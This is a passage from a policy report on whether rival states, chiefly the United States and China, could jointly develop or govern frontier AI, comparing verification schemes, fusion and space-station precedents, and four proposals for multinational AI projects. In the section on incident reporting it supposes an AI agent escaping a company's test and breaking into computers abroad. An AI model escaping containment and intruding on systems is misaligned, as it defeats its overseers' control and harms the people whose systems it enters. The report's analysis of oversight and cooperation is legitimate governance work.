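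Anthropic and OpenAI instead try to distinguish between users. They keep their weights private and use safeguards to block dangerous requests. This protects against misuse by customers, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the safeguards off, as the companies did for the government testers. Rivals building a model together would both want to hold the weights.

### Parity

Two rivals might become so evenly matched that small gains by either would change little. For that to happen, the gap between them would have to stay small and each further improvement would have to add little military power.

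The two American companies found weaknesses in encryption separately, which suggests that such discoveries don't stay exclusive for long. They also warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is a short lead compared with the four years the United States had the atomic bomb to itself.

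Parity would also reduce what a joint project could leak, because partners who know the same things cannot learn much from each other. This would make L smaller in the earlier inequality, even if AI remained just as dangerous.

But similar models don't give two countries equal military power, because one may have more chips to run them on or years more practice in using them. Parity also lowers the value of a lead mainly when progress is slow, since models can improve a lot in three months when it is fast. Kimi's score on Moonshot's test more than doubled in about that time, even with the security data removed.

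### Defenses that catch up

A lead in attacking is worth less if the other side can protect itself in time. The weaknesses in encryption are a good test because a defense already exists. The US standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect it, and they have moved up their own switch to it by several years, to the first half of 2027. Eight large technology companies supported the NSA's call for others to hurry.

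If governments and companies finish switching to new encryption, the discovery will lose most of its military value. But messages that a spy agency has already recorded will still be protected only by the old encryption, and systems that are hard to update will stay exposed longest.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary software flaws, because a software owner can use the same model an attacker would use and find the flaw first. Moonshot uses this argument to defend open-weight models, which could help small organizations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

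Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defense, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Bombing poses a similar problem, since software updates cannot protect an air base from AI-assisted targeting. New defenses may also have weaknesses. In the same week as the warnings about current encryption, Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on standards designed for the quantum era. Caputo and colleagues report that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.

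Defenders also need to know about a weakness before they can fix it. For now the American government and two American companies know the details of the new weaknesses, and China presumably does not. Nobody has reported that the United States is using these weaknesses to spy, but a Chinese official would be unwise to assume it isn't.

### A ban that inspectors could check

Governments could also agree not to use frontier AI for war. The agreement could lower AI's military value only if each government could detect cheating early enough to respond.

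Belfield describes several ways to monitor the chips that frontier AI needs. Auditors could receive regular reports from the largest data centers and inspect chips for tampering. They could also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an unreported training run. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use nuclear goods that governments already control.

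These methods would show whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors might find a large secret training run, but they could not tell whether a model was planning deliveries for a supermarket or for an army. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, and it is already in use almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe think this combination makes agreements nearly impossible. Open-weight models add to the problem because nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

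If governments banned the training of more powerful models, they would not have to judge what each model was for. Barnett and Scher, who work at a nonprofit that has long warned about extinction from AI, want governments to develop the ability to impose such a halt. A halt would leave today's models in military hands but stop either side from pulling far ahead. They concede that it would be difficult to put in place and might have to last decades while researchers learned to make AI safe.

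The main objection is that progress may not need so much visible hardware. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his approach. Governments also have trouble tracking the chips they already restrict. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is correct, the chips got past American export controls.

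Barnett and Scher also consider a cruder alternative, in which countries keep AI at a safe level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Each project would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt it. Meeting both conditions would be difficult, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

### One side winning outright

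Frontier AI also loses military value once one side has won the contest. In one scenario, drawing on ideas from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. A lead in AI would then no longer decide the contest between the United States and China, because the United States would already have won it.

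The government would have to stay ahead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war and keep control of the AI itself. Barnett and Scher think this is unacceptably dangerous. The strongest objection is that a lead would look more valuable than ever during the race. A country that expected to lose permanently would have a reason to attack before its rival finished.

Afterward the two countries might well work together, much as the United States and Russia did in 1993. But the loser would join on the winner's terms, so they would not be rivals pooling their programs.

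### A short peak or a slow spread

How long AI might remain decisive depends on how fast it develops. According to a note from Forethought, American leaders might come to expect an intelligence explosion, in which, for example, AI algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. Or they might expect AI to be "only" as important as electricity, flight or the internet. Forethought considers something close to the second belief more likely.

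The argument that AI's military value will have a short, intense peak assumes that AI can take over AI research. The leading country would then use its models to build better ones, and a lead of a few months could become very large. Military value would be greatest during this period, and rivals would be least willing to share. The value of a lead might fall afterward, once the models approached some limit or one side had won. One objection is that the leading country would still need time to build factories and train soldiers, so the other side might be able to catch up.

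Those who expect slow diffusion think AI will follow earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change economies and armies because people had to reorganize their work around them. Maven supports this view, since the Pentagon took most of a decade to get from its first attempts to the strikes on Iran. But software spreads much faster than power stations did, and the encryption findings are pushing governments and companies to make in months the changes they had planned to make over years.

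Slow diffusion would not necessarily make AI safe to share. Every army depends on electricity, but no country has a lead in it that could win a war. Armed forces have used aircraft for more than a century, and a large lead in them can still matter. AI might become like electricity if every country could get equally good models, but combat aircraft are the better comparison if the best models stay expensive and secret.

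The events of 2026 partly support both views. The models improved very quickly, but armed forces were slower to integrate them. While that delay lasts, a rival has some chance to catch up before a lead turns into military power.

### Signs that military value was falling

Several observations, all independent of any joint project, would suggest that AI was losing its military value. Each could also mislead.

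| Observation | Why it would count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lift secrecy on AI research into hacking and code-breaking | They did this with magnetic fusion in 1958 | The secrets may have leaked already, as with laser fusion in 1993 |
| Armed forces are content with models several years old | A lead in the newest models no longer helps them | They may have quarreled with a supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic |
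| Newer models do no better against networks with active defenders | Progress has leveled off or defenses have caught up | Labs may be keeping their best models secret |
| Owners usually fix flaws before attackers can use them | Defense is winning in cyber operations | Targeting and planning may still favor the side with better AI |
| War games between evenly matched forces no longer turn on who has the better AI | A lead has stopped being decisive | The players may not know what the newest models can do |

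The last of these would be the most direct evidence, but armed forces rarely publish such results. Secrecy and export rules are easier to observe, and in late 2026 both were becoming stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models. In October China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with limits on tools that use AI to find flaws.

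## What rivals could pool in AI

The United States and China are unlikely to build a frontier model together while both guard their AI technology. But rivals could work together on AI without sharing their best models, just as the space station's partners never shared their rockets. Most suggestions for such work concern AI safety, which includes keeping AI systems reliable and checking what they can do.

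### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge each kind of safety work by four risks:

1. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. For example, partners who study how AI might attack a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
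4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a secret way into shared software.

Safety work can unintentionally make AI more capable. Companies train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, partly to make the models safer, and the same training makes them more useful.

Bucknall and his colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification methods, which check whether a claim about an AI system is true, and on protocols, which are written rules and best practices. They expect cooperation to be harder on evaluations, which test what a model can do, and on shared infrastructure such as research computers. Developing protocols together reveals little to a rival because the partners mostly write down what they all already know.

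These judgments rest on reasoning rather than experiments. They predate the hacking and code-breaking results of 2026, which have probably made tests of dangerous abilities more sensitive to share.

The study cites ITER and the space station as examples of rivals sharing a cost too large for one country. That motive applies to few of the study's own suggestions, since agreeing on a definition or a test costs little. According to the study, ITER is also nine years behind schedule, and private fusion companies may overtake it. A joint AI laboratory that moved as slowly would be studying models no longer in use.

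Another of the study's examples fits AI safety better. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The United States gave this technology away rather than pooling it, but the example shows that a country can have good reason to improve a rival's safety even when the weapon is decisive.

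### What each kind of work would leak

If two countries agree to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, an inspector needs to know how much a data center used, but not what the model was learning. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Verification can still leak secrets, because an inspector inside a data center may notice how its security works. A country that helped design the monitoring equipment could also leave in a flaw that would help that country cheat. Bucknall and his colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

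Evaluations are riskier to share when they test for dangerous abilities. To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use would also help an attacker. Such techniques can be as simple as telling a model to "think step by step," which once improved results on many tasks. A good test also gives a rival's engineers a score to aim for. Rivals could avoid most of these risks by sharing only the software that runs the tests, or by testing for faults such as biased answers instead of dangerous abilities.

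Sharing incident reports could reveal what a country's AI models can do. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test and broke into computers in a rival country, a quick warning might keep that country's government from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But a useful warning would have to explain how the agent got in, which would expose some of the model's abilities.

Research on making models safe can require access to the models themselves. Rivals could reveal less to each other by working on open-weight models, which both can already download. But the findings might not hold for the strongest models, and they could also have military uses, since an army would benefit from a model that followed instructions more reliably.

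| Work | What the partners share | What could leak | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to check a claim | Data center security and chip designs | Measure only what the agreement covers |
| Evaluation standards | Tests and scoring rules | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities | Keep tests of hacking and weapons skills at home |
| Incident reporting | What happened and to which systems | What a model can do and which defenses failed | Agree beforehand which details to report |
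| Safety research | Methods, results and sometimes models | Ways to make a model more capable or reliable | Use models that anyone can download |

Much of this would be exchanging information, which does not count as pooling. A joint laboratory for verification tools could count if the two countries used it instead of separate national ones. A partial precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements.

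Bucknall and his colleagues also describe a shared computing cluster for safety research, which would be closer to ITER because the partners would split a large cost. They think it would be hard for a partner to misuse a shared system unnoticed. But the cluster would need advanced chips, and American export controls exist largely to keep such chips from China.

### Four plans for building AI together

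Some writers want countries to go further and develop frontier AI jointly. Forethought has drafted a treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organization. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

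Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to win ordinary votes alone, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' combined 67 percent would be just enough to pass a major decision if everyone else objected.

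Several precautions are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it succeeds. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders could shut the data centers down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the models and divide them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock one. However, the plan does not explain how to protect a model after it is unlocked. Forethought calls the proposal a work in progress, and its author has since become more hesitant about it.

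*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers and computers but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. According to the paper, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. It argues that without such a partnership, other countries will have to depend on foreign AI or fall behind.

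The partners would run a few central facilities and contribute money, equipment, data or staff. They would share what they developed together and protect what each brought in, much as ITER's members do. AI companies, however, rely more on trade secrets than on patents. The proposal leaves open whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally or release them.

Abecassis and his colleagues argue that the partnership could find enough talent because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have already moved to American companies, and many may not want to return. The partnership would also depend on American chips at first.

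Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its democratic allies and Western companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and receive different levels of access. The United States would consult the other members but make the final decisions. The data centers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. If a pilot project succeeded, chipmakers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, which would gradually draw in the remaining private projects.

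Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a more open project. In Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the proposed "CERN for AI" would develop AI for civilian use, in four steps:

1. Companies and countries design chips and data centers that even the most capable governments could not break into.
2. They pool their work on safety and agree on how to build stronger models without losing control of them.
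3. They combine computing power, engineers and methods to build models far beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the models.

Members could join gradually. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. Brundage wants the United States to lead at first, but he thinks the project can't put off the question of Chinese membership for long. He has no settled answer on military use, which he considers one of the hardest problems.

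| | Intelsat-style project | Bridge-power partnership | US-led allied partnership | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others can buy shares | Mid-sized AI countries | The United States, allies and Western companies | A few countries and companies at first; eventually all countries |
| Ownership | The organization owns the models | Members would decide, probably with shared licenses | Governments and companies invest together | Not settled |
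| Security | Divided models and shutdown switches | Computers in member countries where possible | American agencies protect sites in the United States | Secure chips and data centers come first |
| Control | The United States has a majority, with limits on major decisions | Members oversee managers who can act quickly | The United States decides after consulting others | Broad input from governments and the public |
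| China | May join, but not as a founder | Outside | Outside, but may receive evidence about the project | Could join, perhaps early |

### Why most of the plans stop at allies

The station and ITER were unusual because they included a rival, and most of these plans leave rivals out. Belfield considers a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI has too many military uses and the risk of theft is too high. He thinks CERN, ITER and the station are poor models because they had no significant military uses. This overstates the difference, since rockets have military uses too, but the station's partners could keep those uses separate from the shared project. Nobody has shown how to do the same with a frontier model's dangerous abilities.

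Forethought's proposal would let China join, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. But China would have to stop training its own frontier models in return for a minority share. The Soviet Union stayed out of the original Intelsat, which at the time offered newcomers little influence. China would be giving up more than the Soviet Union would have, because it already has strong AI companies.

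An allied project might still lead to a wider one. Freedom was a Western allied project for nine years before Russia joined, and by then its members had agreed on rules for dividing the work. Brundage's plan follows a similar order. But China is in a stronger position than Russia was after the Soviet collapse.

An allied project could also reassure a rival without letting it join. Belfield argues that a government would find it harder to hide a large training run, or plan a surprise attack, if it had to involve its allies. The project could show rivals edited versions of its safety tests. He concedes that China might still feel threatened, because the project would continue to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips.

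### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official contact between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage than any of these plans. President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Officials then held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes it as the countries' first AI dialogue, but Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024.

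When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. The governments planned the next exchange for November. They also agreed to work faster on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

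A channel for reporting AI incidents is useful only if both governments know what to report. Bucknall and his colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on how serious an incident must be to be reported and which details to share. Without such an agreement, a government that feared revealing its models' abilities could decide that very few incidents qualified for reporting.

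Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

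The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes that agreement. Even if both governments keep to it, it would still allow extensive military use of AI, since American commanders already said that humans made the final decisions to shoot in Iran.

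The two countries were still competing over the technology itself. Washington tightened limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls.

American officials also object to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One official has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. If the accusation is true, Chinese engineers learned from an American model without seeing its weights or joining any project. That weakens the argument that refusing to cooperate keeps know-how at home, but the accusation also gives Washington another reason to distrust a Chinese partner. Any joint project that let members use its models would face the same problem, because a member could use the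 outputs to train its own model.

### The case for national control

The United States was able to offer to build a tokamak with the Soviet Union because the Energy Department ran the American fusion program. The US government has no comparable AI program. Companies lead frontier AI development and own almost all the chips. Forethought expects this to make an international project harder to set up unless governments can hire expertise quickly.

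National control of AI could let each government sign an agreement and carry it out. A government that owned the models could put them into a joint project or stop a training run without persuading a company's shareholders. It could also protect the models better by vetting staff closely and making them work in secure buildings. Brundage notes that companies would probably need special permission under antitrust law to combine some of their work. But merging American and Chinese AI work would require both governments to take control, and one of them acting alone might only alarm the other.

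A government program would also not have to profit from each new model. This could make it easier to slow down when a model looked unsafe, although a government that feared losing to a rival would be under pressure to hurry too.

### The case against it

State ownership could give AI a stronger military purpose. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks a national project best for security, but worst for keeping the peace, avoiding a race and preventing misuse. These are his own judgments, and the allied project, which he prefers, comes first on five of the seven. His reasoning is still plausible, because a rival would have more to fear from a government's model than from one owned by a company selling to the public.

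Secrecy would probably increase as well. The US government hid the money for its wartime atomic bomb project from Congress and even from the vice president. Secrecy also helped cause Cold War panics in which Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers or missiles than the United States. If two countries ran secret national AI programs, each could overestimate the other in the same way.

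The history of fusion suggests that state ownership alone doesn't lead to sharing. Governments owned both magnetic and inertial confinement research but kept much of the inertial work in weapons laboratories. An AI program that a government took over for its military value would probably be restricted in the same way.

Belfield estimates that nationalizing the companies by buying them at market prices would also cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without fair payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. Brundage is somewhat hopeful because AI began in companies, whereas nuclear technology began in a military project. Companies have foreign customers to keep, so they may be more open to civilian cooperation than a weapons program would be.

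Governments can make agreements about AI companies without owning them. ITER's members bind their private suppliers by contract, and governments could pass laws that require AI companies to admit inspectors or report incidents. Such laws would be enough for most of the safety work rivals could do together. Governments would need much more control over the companies to merge their frontier programs, but the programs' military value is already a strong reason not to merge them.

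### Who would want to share the cost

Governments also pooled their fusion and space station programs to share the cost. AI companies can still raise money from investors who expect large profits, and a joint project would require the companies to share those profits.

Rising costs could change that. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest computing cluster will cost about $21 billion, up from $3 billion. Belfield expects single training runs to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if past trends continue. Companies might then need public money, which would give governments more control over AI and a reason to look for partners. But the United States would probably ask its wealthy allies first, as it did with Space Station Freedom.
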